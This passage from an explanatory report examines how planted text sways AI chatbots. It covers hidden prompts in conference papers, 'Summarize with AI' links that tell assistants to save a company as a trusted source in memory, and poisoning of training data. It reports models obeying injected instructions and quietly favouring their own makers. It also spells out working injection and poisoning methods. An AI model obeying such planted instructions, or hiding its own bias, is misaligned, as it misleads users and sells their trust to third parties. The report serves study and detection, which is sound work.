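The matches also don't prove that a hidden request for praise would have worked on the same reviewers. A model can add two harmless phrases to an honest assessment, but obeying an instruction to overrate a bad paper would make the assessment dishonest. A reviewer may also overlook an odd phrase in the third paragraph but notice a high score for a paper that seemed weak.

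In a separate test, Rao and colleagues added a hidden line to papers, requesting a rating of 9 or 10 out of 10. The average rating rose from 7.0 to 8.24 for 50 papers from ICLR 2024 and from 6.96 to 8.6 for 50 rejected papers. These are large increases, but a model that always obeyed would have averaged at least 9. The invented citation, by comparison, had appeared in nearly every review.

ICML also tested whether the choice of policy affected which papers it accepted. Among papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Allowing reviewers to use models therefore made almost no difference on average, though the many reviewers who ignored the ban would have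 made the two groups more alike.

This result provides little evidence about hidden requests for praise. If such requests had raised the score of one paper in a hundred by a whole point, the average score would have risen by only 0.01.

### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS hid instructions in its papers later in 2026. Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that he had shared it with the NeurIPS team. Several reviewers complained on social media.

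Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. He rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a Reddit discussion, but he thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

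The NeurIPS organisers replied that they were telling every reviewer who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers. They would not discuss the prompts in detail because that would make them less effective. Their reply doesn't help an author whose reviewer marks the paper down without telling anyone. A notice to all reviewers would have protected more authors, and the prompts might still have worked, since ICML caught 506 people with a trap that was already public.

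Auer also objected that setting a trap presumes bad faith and damages trust between reviewers and organisers. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review. Shah replied that ICML's approach had received "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot. The objection about trust seems weaker at ICML, where reviewers had agreed to the ban and some authors had submitted papers on the understanding that nobody would show them to a chatbot.

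The phrases used at NeurIPS may be a more serious problem. The Transmitter gives "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper" as examples, and an honest reviewer could easily write either. ICML reduced this risk by drawing phrases for each paper from a long list, but Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed for NeurIPS and in her own submission. If the phrases in those prompts were also the same, ICML's error rate would not apply, and the risk of a false accusation would depend on how often people write those phrases.

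### Rules for authors

The conferences that hid instructions in papers do not let authors hide requests for praise. ICML forbids prompt injection by authors and told them it would use software to look for it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that if a paper breaks this rule, the conference may reject every paper submitted by any of its authors. The head of a research group could lose all their submissions because of hidden text they knew nothing about.

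On 14 February 2026, two days after reviewing began, ICML added that it would not penalise prompts that "merely seek to detect" reviewers' use of language models. Lin had also made this distinction. ICLR treats an author's hidden prompt as collusion if it leads to a positive AI-written review, though it would be hard to prove that the prompt had that effect.

NeurIPS (2026) also prohibits authors from using prompt injections, but its handbook describes a "gray zone" in which authors adjust a paper's visible text so that a model will review it favourably. The conference planned to let reviewers use an approved model on some papers, and the handbook warns them that authors may have done this. One reason it gives for the warning is to avoid penalising authors who wrote for people instead of machines.

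## "Summarize with AI" buttons that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to save instructions in AI assistants' memory through website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". They called the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Hidden text in a conference paper usually affects one review at a time, but an instruction saved in memory could still have an effect months later, which makes it more useful to a company looking for customers.

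### What happens after a click

Most major AI assistants accept links that contain a prompt, usually after "?q=" in the web address. Clicking the link opens the assistant with the prompt already in the text box. This is harmless if the prompt only asks for a summary of the page.

The prompts that Microsoft found also included instructions to save something to the assistant's memory. One told the assistant to summarise a financial blog's article and remember the blog as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics in future conversations". The user gets the expected summary, and if the assistant obeys the rest of the prompt, it also saves a note about the blog.

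Microsoft used an invented website to show how a "Summarize with AI" button can write to an assistant's memory. One of its screenshots, described in The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, shows the button on an article called "10 Tips for Better Productivity in 2026". After the click, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source.

The link puts its command in the user's own message, so training a model to put its user's requests ahead of commands in a web page doesn't help. In June 2026, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested an instruction placed in a web page. Only one of the 12 assistants obeyed it, and three warned the user. An assistant that passed this test could still obey the same words in a pre-filled prompt, where they look like an ordinary request from its user.

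### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an AI assistant's memory for promotional purposes, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites. The most aggressive contained a complete sales pitch for the assistant to remember, including a product's features.

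Microsoft counted fifty different prompts, but its report does not give the number of people who received the links, the number who clicked or the number of assistants that saved a note. It also omits the total number of links reviewed, so readers can't work out what share contained such a request. The sample would not include buttons that appeared only on websites and were never emailed. Microsoft found that companies in many industries had adopted the technique and suggests that it is already widespread, but 31 companies is a small number, and the practice could be either common or rare.

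The report gives no success rate either. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot, its own assistant. The report's examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a forgotten click on a blog. Microsoft does not identify a real customer who bought something because of a planted note.

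### A growth hack with free tools

The researchers traced the prompts to publicly available tools. One was CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website. Another, according to Search Engine Journal, was AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links.

The marketer Metehan Yesilyurt introduced the CiteMET method in June 2025. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) included sample links for ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI Mode, along with a free link generator and a WordPress plugin. The Claude link included an instruction to remember Yesilyurt's site as a "go-to source" on AI and search engine optimisation. Yesilyurt also suggested running a campaign before Black Friday, so that shoppers' assistants would already have a note about the brand when the sales began.

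Yesilyurt wrote that the method was working and included screenshots of traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. But people using the summary links could have produced those visits even if no assistant had saved a note. A better test would have given half the visitors a button that only asked for a summary, then compared how often the two groups' assistants later recommended the site. Yesilyurt also acknowledged in the post that the method had problems with the free version of ChatGPT.

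Sellers of the method disagree with others in the trade about how far its influence extends. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* compares it to building an email list and suggests the conversations might enter the training data of future models. Search Engine Land says the buttons don't retrain models or directly influence Google's AI Overviews and may only help one user's assistant remember a site. That narrower description fits Microsoft's account of what the links do.

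Search Engine Land also describes the buttons as shortcuts that let readers save a page in their assistant's memory. That would be fair if their labels mentioned the request to remember the site, but Search Engine Journal objected that the links don't disclose it. Without that disclosure, a reader who clicks for a summary hasn't agreed to a lasting recommendation.

### How often a planted note is saved and used

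The most detailed later measurements come from *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026), a study of text planted in documents. For the note to have an effect, the assistant must save it, recall it in a later conversation and answer differently because of it. The study measured each step separately.

The researchers added text to news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to try to make an assistant save a false fact about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. In one version, the text was a fake user review. In the other, one language model wrote an instruction, a second explained why it had failed, and the process repeated until the wording worked well. The researchers then started new conversations, half of them on subjects related to the false fact.

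| Model | Saved, fake review | Saved, refined instruction | Recalled, related subject | Used once recalled, related subject | Used once recalled, unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 5% |
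| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 6% |

These figures are for notes about beliefs, preferences and conversational behaviour, saved by models that control their own memory. Multiplying the rates for each step gives a rough overall rate, which for GPT-5.5 and the refined instruction is 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%, on related subjects. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated overall rates of 41% to 74% on related subjects, depending on the model, and no more than 1% on unrelated ones.

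A saved note can therefore influence answers to questions unrelated to the original article, but probably not to every question. The note about Marta Quell might affect an answer about insulation, but is much less likely to affect one about the dairy manager's holiday.

The researchers also tried some of their successful instructions on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted note in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The method therefore worked outside the laboratory, but the rates are high partly because the researchers chose instructions that had already worked.

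The percentages can't be applied directly to the buttons. A marketer's plain request to "remember" a site is less sophisticated than the refined instruction, but it arrives in the user's message instead of a document. The tests of defences suggest this difference matters. Under one set of instructions not to save notes from outside content, GPT-5.5 saved the planted note 1.2% of the time, or 15.2% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. The models still saved notes when a user directly asked them to, as they should. A pre-filled prompt looks like a direct request from the user, so this defence would probably do little against it.

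A saved note can also last for many sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, traces an instruction planted in an agent's first session. Letta, the agent's memory system, was still supplying the instruction to the agent before session 20. The example shows that the text remained available, but not that it changed an answer at that point.

### Changes to the links and to memory

Whether one click is enough depends on the assistant. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that ChatGPT used to submit a pre-filled prompt as soon as the page opened. Tenable, a security company, told OpenAI about the problem in April 2025 and found in May that it remained after OpenAI's first fix. In July, OpenAI told Tenable that it had added protections against automatic submission.

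*ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (eeriemyxi, 2026) reports that by January 2026 ChatGPT put a link's prompt in the text box but deliberately did not send it. In *It's Dead Jim?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the same change stopped ChatGPT from working as a browser's default search engine. Microsoft's later statement that the links "execute automatically" was therefore probably too general. ChatGPT users could read the prompt before pressing Enter, though someone who has just clicked a summary button may not bother.

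For a time, reading the prompt would not always have protected Claude users. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* showed that a link could put text in Claude's prompt box that the user couldn't see, though the user still had to press Enter. Anthropic fixed this, but Oasis Security later found a flaw in Claude's desktop app that removed the need to press Enter. It is less clear what Google and Perplexity have done about pre-filled links.

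OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT's memory works. The original version, launched in April 2024, saved separate facts and relied on strong cues such as the word "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system, expanded in June 2026, that builds memory in the background from past conversations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* explains that users now see a prose profile divided into subjects such as work and travel, instead of a list.

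This may make planted notes harder to find. "Quell is a trusted source on refrigeration" would look odd as its own item in a list, but could easily blend into a paragraph about the manager's work. The system may also pick up a company's name from a summarised article even if the prompt never asks it to remember anything. But it revises old information, so a planted note might not last. OpenAI's published tests measure how well ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and stays current, but not whether it rejects notes that a third party planted.

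### Checking for a planted note

A planted note affects only one user. If the manager's chatbot keeps recommending Quell in new conversations and a colleague's never does, memory is a plausible cause. The difference could also be due to chance, because answers vary. Search Engine Journal mentions research by SparkToro, a marketing research firm, that found different brand recommendations on nearly every query. Both people would therefore need to ask the same question several times.

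The manager can then look for the note. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete anything they don't remember creating. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the profile in ChatGPT may omit details. ChatGPT may also list "Sources" below an answer, such as a saved memory or past chat it used, but this list can be incomplete too. OpenAI removes this list from conversations shared by link, so an investigator should ask to see the original on the manager's account.

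A suspicious note doesn't prove that a company planted it, since the manager may have asked the assistant to remember Quell after a successful project. The conversation in which the assistant saved the note should help show where it came from, but a pre-filled prompt will appear there as the manager's own message. An investigator should therefore compare that message with the link behind the button on Quell's website. The manager's browser history may also contain the full link.

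The investigator can also test the note's effect by deleting it. If Quell appeared in nine of ten answers before the deletion and one of ten afterwards, the note was probably responsible. The investigator should copy the note first, because deleting it also removes evidence. If the recommendations continue, ChatGPT may still be drawing on the old conversation. OpenAI says that fully removing a saved memory means deleting the note, the chat where it began and any other copies, and that the change can take time. A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" allows a quicker comparison because it ignores existing memories. A new account would also lack the note.

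Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This might reveal the note, but the references could still look independent. OpenAI says ChatGPT can use memory when it writes a web search query, so a note about Quell could lead it to search for her by name and cite the ordinary pages it finds.

Users can hover over a button to see where its link leads. The prompt is often readable in the address, but Yesilyurt suggested using link shorteners to track clicks, and a shortened link would hide the prompt.

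Organisations can search their records for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". Microsoft published search queries for email, Teams messages and clicks. A match in an email shows only that someone received the link, and a recorded click doesn't show that an assistant saved anything. The organisation would still have to check that person's memory settings.

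The searches also miss some links because they look for particular assistants' names in the web domain and for a prompt in one of two standard places in the address. They would match Yesilyurt's sample links for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity but miss the Google link, which uses Google's ordinary search domain, and the Grok link, which uses X's domain. If Microsoft used similar searches to collect its 50 examples, it would have missed links like these too.

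## Planted web text that ends up in training data

A model can also learn planted text during training, so a favourable answer can result from both planting and training. Suppose Marta Quell's friends praised her on trade forums in 2024, and a developer trained a model on those forums in 2025. If the model then praised her because of those posts, both explanations would be true.

Web text goes through several steps before a model learns from it. A program called a crawler downloads the page. Other software extracts the readable text, throws out pages that look like spam or are in an unwanted language, and removes duplicates. The developer trains the model on what remains, mixed with other text, and then trains it further to act as an assistant. Planted text can disappear at any step. Most experiments on tampering with training data, which researchers call poisoning, have skipped the early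 steps by adding the text directly to the data.

### From a comment section to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the early steps too. Computational propaganda usually means using automated accounts to spread a message to people, but here the intended readers are crawlers and, later, language models. The researchers estimated the chance that a stranger's comment on an ordinary website would end up in training data:

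Pr[included] = Pr[page has comments] × Pr[comment survives extraction] × Pr[page survives filtering]

They found signs of a comment section on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive. To avoid posting false claims on real websites, they replaced the comments in saved pages with their own passages, which averaged about 38 words. The extraction software kept 71.9% of these passages. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5% passed the filters for Dolma 3, an openly published training set. Multiplying these three percentages gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

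The 3.4% probably overstates how many pages a stranger can easily write on. In a separate count from the same archive, about 23% of the pages with comment sections accepted posts without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the 0.13% to about 0.03%. Some websites also hold comments for approval or block automated posts, but the researchers could not tell from saved pages which ones do.

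For a page that has a comment section, the chance is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055). This figure fits someone leaving a comment better than 0.13%, which is the chance for a page picked at random. Both figures assume that the crawler visits after the comment appears.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, but this comparison overstates the danger. To affect 0.13% of pages, someone would have to comment on every page with a comment section, or roughly 85 million pages in one of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots. The planted text would also be only a few dozen words on each page, whereas a Wikipedia document is an entire article.

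### What the filters remove

The 5.5% is the share of pages that passed all three filters. The first filter removed pages with signs of poor text, such as heavy repetition, and kept 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, mostly by removing pages that were not in English, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest. All three filters apply to the whole page, so a comment's chances of surviving depend mainly on the article above it. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% survived, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

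None of these filters checks facts. One of the simulated comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page passed.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. Strings of random characters survived the rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

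Removing duplicates may also help less than expected. It made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test because the software compared whole documents, and the same comment posted under two different articles appears in two different documents. A page that stays online can also enter a training set more than once. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a large open collection of training text. FineWeb's developers had removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing them across the whole collection would have left 58 million articles.

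A developer can instead filter by subject or source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data, partly because of the Pravda network and partly because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. The developers argue that web text on those subjects shows what the state permits people to write, which may differ from what people think. Such a filter works when a developer already knows which source or subject to distrust, so it would miss, for example, a few dozen planted compliments to a cold-storage consultant.

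Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments differently from the main text of a page, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Dropping all comments would be simpler, but it would also lose people's genuine experiences and arguments, much as a research agent would lose them by blocking Reddit.

### How far the models' preferences moved

To find out how planted comments in training data affect models, Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used three pairs of companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one company, for example on reliability or cost. They put 40 into the training text and kept the other 20 for testing.

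The test compared two versions of an answer, identical except that the companies' names were swapped. The score is how often the model gave a higher probability to the version favouring the promoted company, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows how much higher the scores were than those of a model of the same size trained without planted text. The planted text in these runs was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

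| Parameters | Planted share of training text | Change after initial training | Change after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 points | +1.8 points |
| | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The largest model, with the most planted text, went from 52.5% to 71.5% after initial training, a substantial shift given that the web text around it must have contained plenty about Boeing and Pfizer. After training as an assistant, the same model scored 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the model without planted text. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, that 2.7-point difference could be chance. When the planted text was plain prose with no labels, as most real comments are, the largest model ended 0.3 points below the model without planted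 text.

The amounts of planted text were also large. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even a 0.001% share was about 520,000 tokens. If each passage was about 50 tokens long, each of the 40 passages would have appeared some 260 times, or 26,000 times at the highest share. In a collection the size of FineWeb's English text, which has more than 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be about three million comments of that length.

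In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tampered with 0.1% of the text. In one experiment, the planted text consistently presented one product as better than another, such as HP printers over Epson printers. The models still favoured the promoted products after assistant training, even when users typed no special phrase. Two other kinds of tampering also persisted, but an attempt to make the models comply with harmful requests did not.

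The 2024 study used invented conversations between a user and an assistant, which developers can filter out more easily than ordinary prose. The 0.1% of training data it planted came to 100 million tokens, far more than Quell's friends are likely to write. The study showed that later training does not always erase a preference, but Graf and colleagues' results suggest it can erase most of one.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a harmful behaviour survived later training better in larger models. In the most successful version, where planted text made up 0.1% of the total, the smallest model showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test requests, compared with 92.7% for the largest. That behaviour appeared only when the model met a particular cue, so it may be a poor guide to a general preference.

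### What 250 documents did

A widely repeated figure suggests that much less text would be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that about 250 documents could change a model's behaviour at every size they tested. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text. In these documents, a trigger phrase came just before a run of random tokens.

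With 250 of these documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. One hundred documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. Researchers had generally assumed that someone would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to influence.

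This experiment showed that a trigger can produce gibberish, but not that it can produce lasting favour towards anyone. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes the behaviour as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives assistant training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

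It is also easier to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger than to make it favour a company. Hardly any other text contains the trigger, so almost nothing else in the training data contradicts the planted documents. A planted claim that Boeing is better than Airbus, by contrast, has to compete with everything else written about the two companies.

Even so, the finding that the amount of planted text matters more than its share may apply to preferences too. In Graf and colleagues' study, planted text made up 0.01% of the training data for a 65-million-parameter model and 0.001% for a 709-million-parameter model. The larger model was trained on 11 times as much text overall, so the amounts of planted text were similar, at about 260,000 tokens for the smaller model and 280,000 for the larger. After initial training, the smaller model's preferences had shifted by 9.5 points and the larger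 model's by 11.1, so the extra clean text did not dilute the effect. After assistant training, a shift of 5.5 points remained in the smaller model and 1.5 points in the larger.

Graf and colleagues use the 250-document figure to estimate that someone would have to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages to get comments onto about 250 pages of the final training set. But Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of a typical planted comment. The documents also taught a much simpler behaviour, so the estimate doesn't show that this many comments would make a model favour anyone.

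The harder task for an attacker is getting text into the training data at all, which Graf and colleagues' estimate addresses. Anthropic notes that the number of documents was never the main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### Competing text about the same subject

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when true and false statements compete during continued training, in which a developer updates an existing model with new text. They used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that could already state 52 simple facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal. They trained these models further on text that sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes a plausible wrong one, such as the tiger.

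| Share of the new text that was false | Answers giving the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% to 100% | more than 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, over 55% of answers changed when the false share was between 50% and 100%, but the paper's results show a much lower rate at 50%. The models mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones instead of becoming vaguer, so an investigator could not expect a model to sound unsure about something it had learned from planted text.

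The conditions were extreme, because the new text contained only statements about these facts. In a real update, the planted claims would be a tiny part of a huge mixture. The difference between the rows is still useful, because it shows that the false statements had little effect when nine true ones accompanied each of them.

This suggests that an obscure person's reputation may be easier to change than a famous person's. Thousands of articles describe Kevin Roose, so a few planted compliments would be a small share of the text about him. If the web contains only six pages about Quell and her friends wrote five, almost everything the model could learn about her would be planted. But five pages may be too few for the model to learn anything about her. Copying them widely would help only if enough copies survived filtering and the removal of duplicates.

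Competing text can also disappear from training data while it remains on the web. Li, Haider and colleagues divided state media into government-controlled outlets and editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. In English-language crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose sharply after mid-2024, mainly because independent publishers blocked crawlers. These percentages are based on a 2025 classification applied to every year, but with the 2022 classification the share still rose from 33% to 82%. State media made up less than 1% of all English pages throughout, so the change matters mainly for subjects that few other outlets cover.

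The same could happen to a person. If the newspaper that investigated a businessman blocks crawlers but his own website does not, a new model may learn mostly his version of events.

### From company names to a person's reputation

The preference experiments with companies and products named both options in the question. A dairy manager who asks whom to hire does not mention Quell, so the model would have to produce her name unprompted. None of these experiments tested whether planted text can make a model do that, which is probably harder than creating a slight preference between two names already in the question.

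The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones and had much simpler assistant training. Graf and colleagues used one round of training on example conversations. Commercial developers add several more stages, which might remove a planted preference completely. But larger models may learn more from a few mentions, so the results for small models could either overstate or understate the effect on commercial ones.

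Outsiders usually don't know what data a commercial model was trained on. Graf and colleagues relied on Common Crawl and one set of filters, but a large developer may run its own crawler, pay for private archives, repeat sources it trusts or exclude comments. A comment with a 4% chance of entering Dolma 3 could have almost no chance of entering one company's training data and a much higher chance of entering another's.

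### Whether this has happened to a deployed model

Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed model favours a particular person because someone planted text in its training data. Llama 3's hostility to Roose may well have come from training, but there is no sign that anyone planted text to cause it.

The nearest evidence concerns governments. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) compared Chinese news that the state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, shared long stretches of wording with the state's texts. Among documents that mentioned some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could also complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases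 from the state's texts, which suggests that their training data included those texts.

The researchers then continued training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on similar subjects had a weaker effect. The model went through standard assistant training in English between the news training and the test, so a preference can survive at least some later training in a model ten times the size of Graf and colleagues' largest. However, Llama 2 was probably easier to influence because it had seen relatively little Chinese text beforehand.

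Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking political questions in both Chinese and English. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. They rated the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and showed no preference on questions that weren't about China. Several other commercial models were also more favourable in Chinese, including on real users' questions that mentioned President Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The researchers later repeated some of the tests with newer models and got similar results.

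Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive on its own. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China for reasons other than state control, and developers may train models to answer differently in different languages. They also could not compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. They argue that the six studies together make state influence through training data the best explanation.

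Even if they are right, most of this text was not planted the way Quell's forum posts would be. The Chinese state wrote it for human readers, and Waight and colleagues believe its influence on AI systems has so far been indirect and unintentional. This case shows that a powerful institution can gain favourable treatment through training data without targeting a model, by publishing a lot of consistent text and suppressing the alternatives, neither of which a consultant with a few helpful friends can do.

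The wording had also spread well beyond its original source, and only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news website. So even an investigator with the complete training set could not rely on web addresses to tell who first wrote a favourable sentence.

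## How to find out why a model favours someone

An investigator who wants to know why a chatbot favours someone has to work backwards from the chatbot's answer to its cause. Most of the researchers and reporters in the cases so far had an easier task, because they already knew the planted text and only had to find out whether it had an effect.

| Case | Route | Who could write the text | Command or assertion | Who saw the effect | How long it lasted | Strength of evidence |
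|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Roose's hidden text | Retrieval | The website's owner | Both | People whose chatbot fetched the page | Unknown | Strong that ChatGPT read it, weak that it caused the praise |
| Thomas Germain's hot-dog page | Retrieval | Anyone with a website | Assertion | Anyone who asked about that subject | At least until the BBC story | Strong for that subject, weak on how often such pages work |
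| Product pages rewritten for AI search | Retrieval | The seller | Mostly assertion | Simulated shoppers | Not measured | Strong in simulations, weak for live products |
| Comment on a forum thread | Retrieval | Anyone with a forum account | Assertion | Simulated users of research agents | Not measured | Good in simulations, untested on commercial agents |
| Government websites | Retrieval, perhaps training | Governments and their contractors | Assertion | People asking about certain subjects | Unknown | Moderate for Russia's Pravda network, weak for Israel's sites |
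| Requests for praise in papers | Document | The paper's authors | Mostly commands | Whoever gave the file to a chatbot | One review | Strong for scores, none for a conference's decision |
| ICML's hidden phrases | Document | The conference's organisers | Command | Reviewers who uploaded a paper | One review | Very strong, but not about praise |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Memory | Any company with a website | Command to save an assertion | One user | Until the user deletes the note | Strong that companies tried it, weak that it worked |
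| Comments in training data | Training | Anyone who can post on a crawled page | Assertion | Every user of the model | Until a new model replaces it | Moderate in small models, none for a deployed one |

Differences in who sees the effect suggest how to look for its cause. An investigator can remove one possible source at a time and check whether the favourable treatment stops. Because answers vary by chance, each test requires asking the same question many times, each time in a new conversation. The investigator also needs to record the date and model version.

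### Checking for favouritism first

Before looking for a cause, the investigator should check whether the chatbot treats Marta Quell better than a rival consultant with similar qualifications and clients, such as Owen Pratt. If it praises Pratt just as warmly, it probably praises everyone. If it praises only Quell, the cause could still be planted text, ordinary training or the company's instructions.

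No two people match exactly, and Pratt may have had less press. Where possible, it is better to change only the name. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to answers labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of the two sets of answers.

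The order of the names can matter too. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* describes a method for ranking prominent people by asking a model, for example, which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing. The researchers ask about every pair in both orders, in case the model tends to pick whichever name comes first. They leave refusals out of the count, so an investigator who copies the method should check whether one name causes more refusals than the other.

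Favouritism can be too slight to notice in a single answer. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts, and scored how favourably the models discussed the companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were disproportionately favourable about their own maker. The study found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The estimated favouritism for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean its models were always favourable about xAI and always unfavourable about the others.

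The result can also depend on the question. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI on this question, although Finke and Casper had found some bias with their news stories. The chatbot may treat Quell and Pratt equally on one question and still favour Quell on another.

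Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much. In the bubble test, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely the bias in its estimate.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Planted text | Ordinary training | Company instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a matched person | That person does worse | Worse if the public record is thinner, the same if the model flatters everyone | That person does worse |
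| Turn search off | Favour stops if it came from a web page, but continues if the model trained on the text | Favour continues | Favour usually continues |
| Remove retrieved pages one at a time | Favour falls when the planted page goes | Little change | Little change |
| Remove hidden text from a document | Favour falls if the hidden text caused it | No change | No change |
| Use a fresh account | Favour stops if it came from a saved note | Favour continues | Favour usually continues |
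| Compare dates | Favour starts soon after a page appears, or with a model trained on it | Favour starts with a new model | Favour starts when the instructions change |
| Ask other companies' models | They share the favour if they read or trained on the same text | They often share it | They don't share it |

The table omits honest web pages because they would give the same results as planted ones. If a trade magazine's fair review prompted the recommendations, they will also stop when search is off. The tests can identify the text responsible, but finding out who wrote it and why requires other evidence, such as an invoice from a GEO firm or the same paragraph appearing on ten websites in one day.

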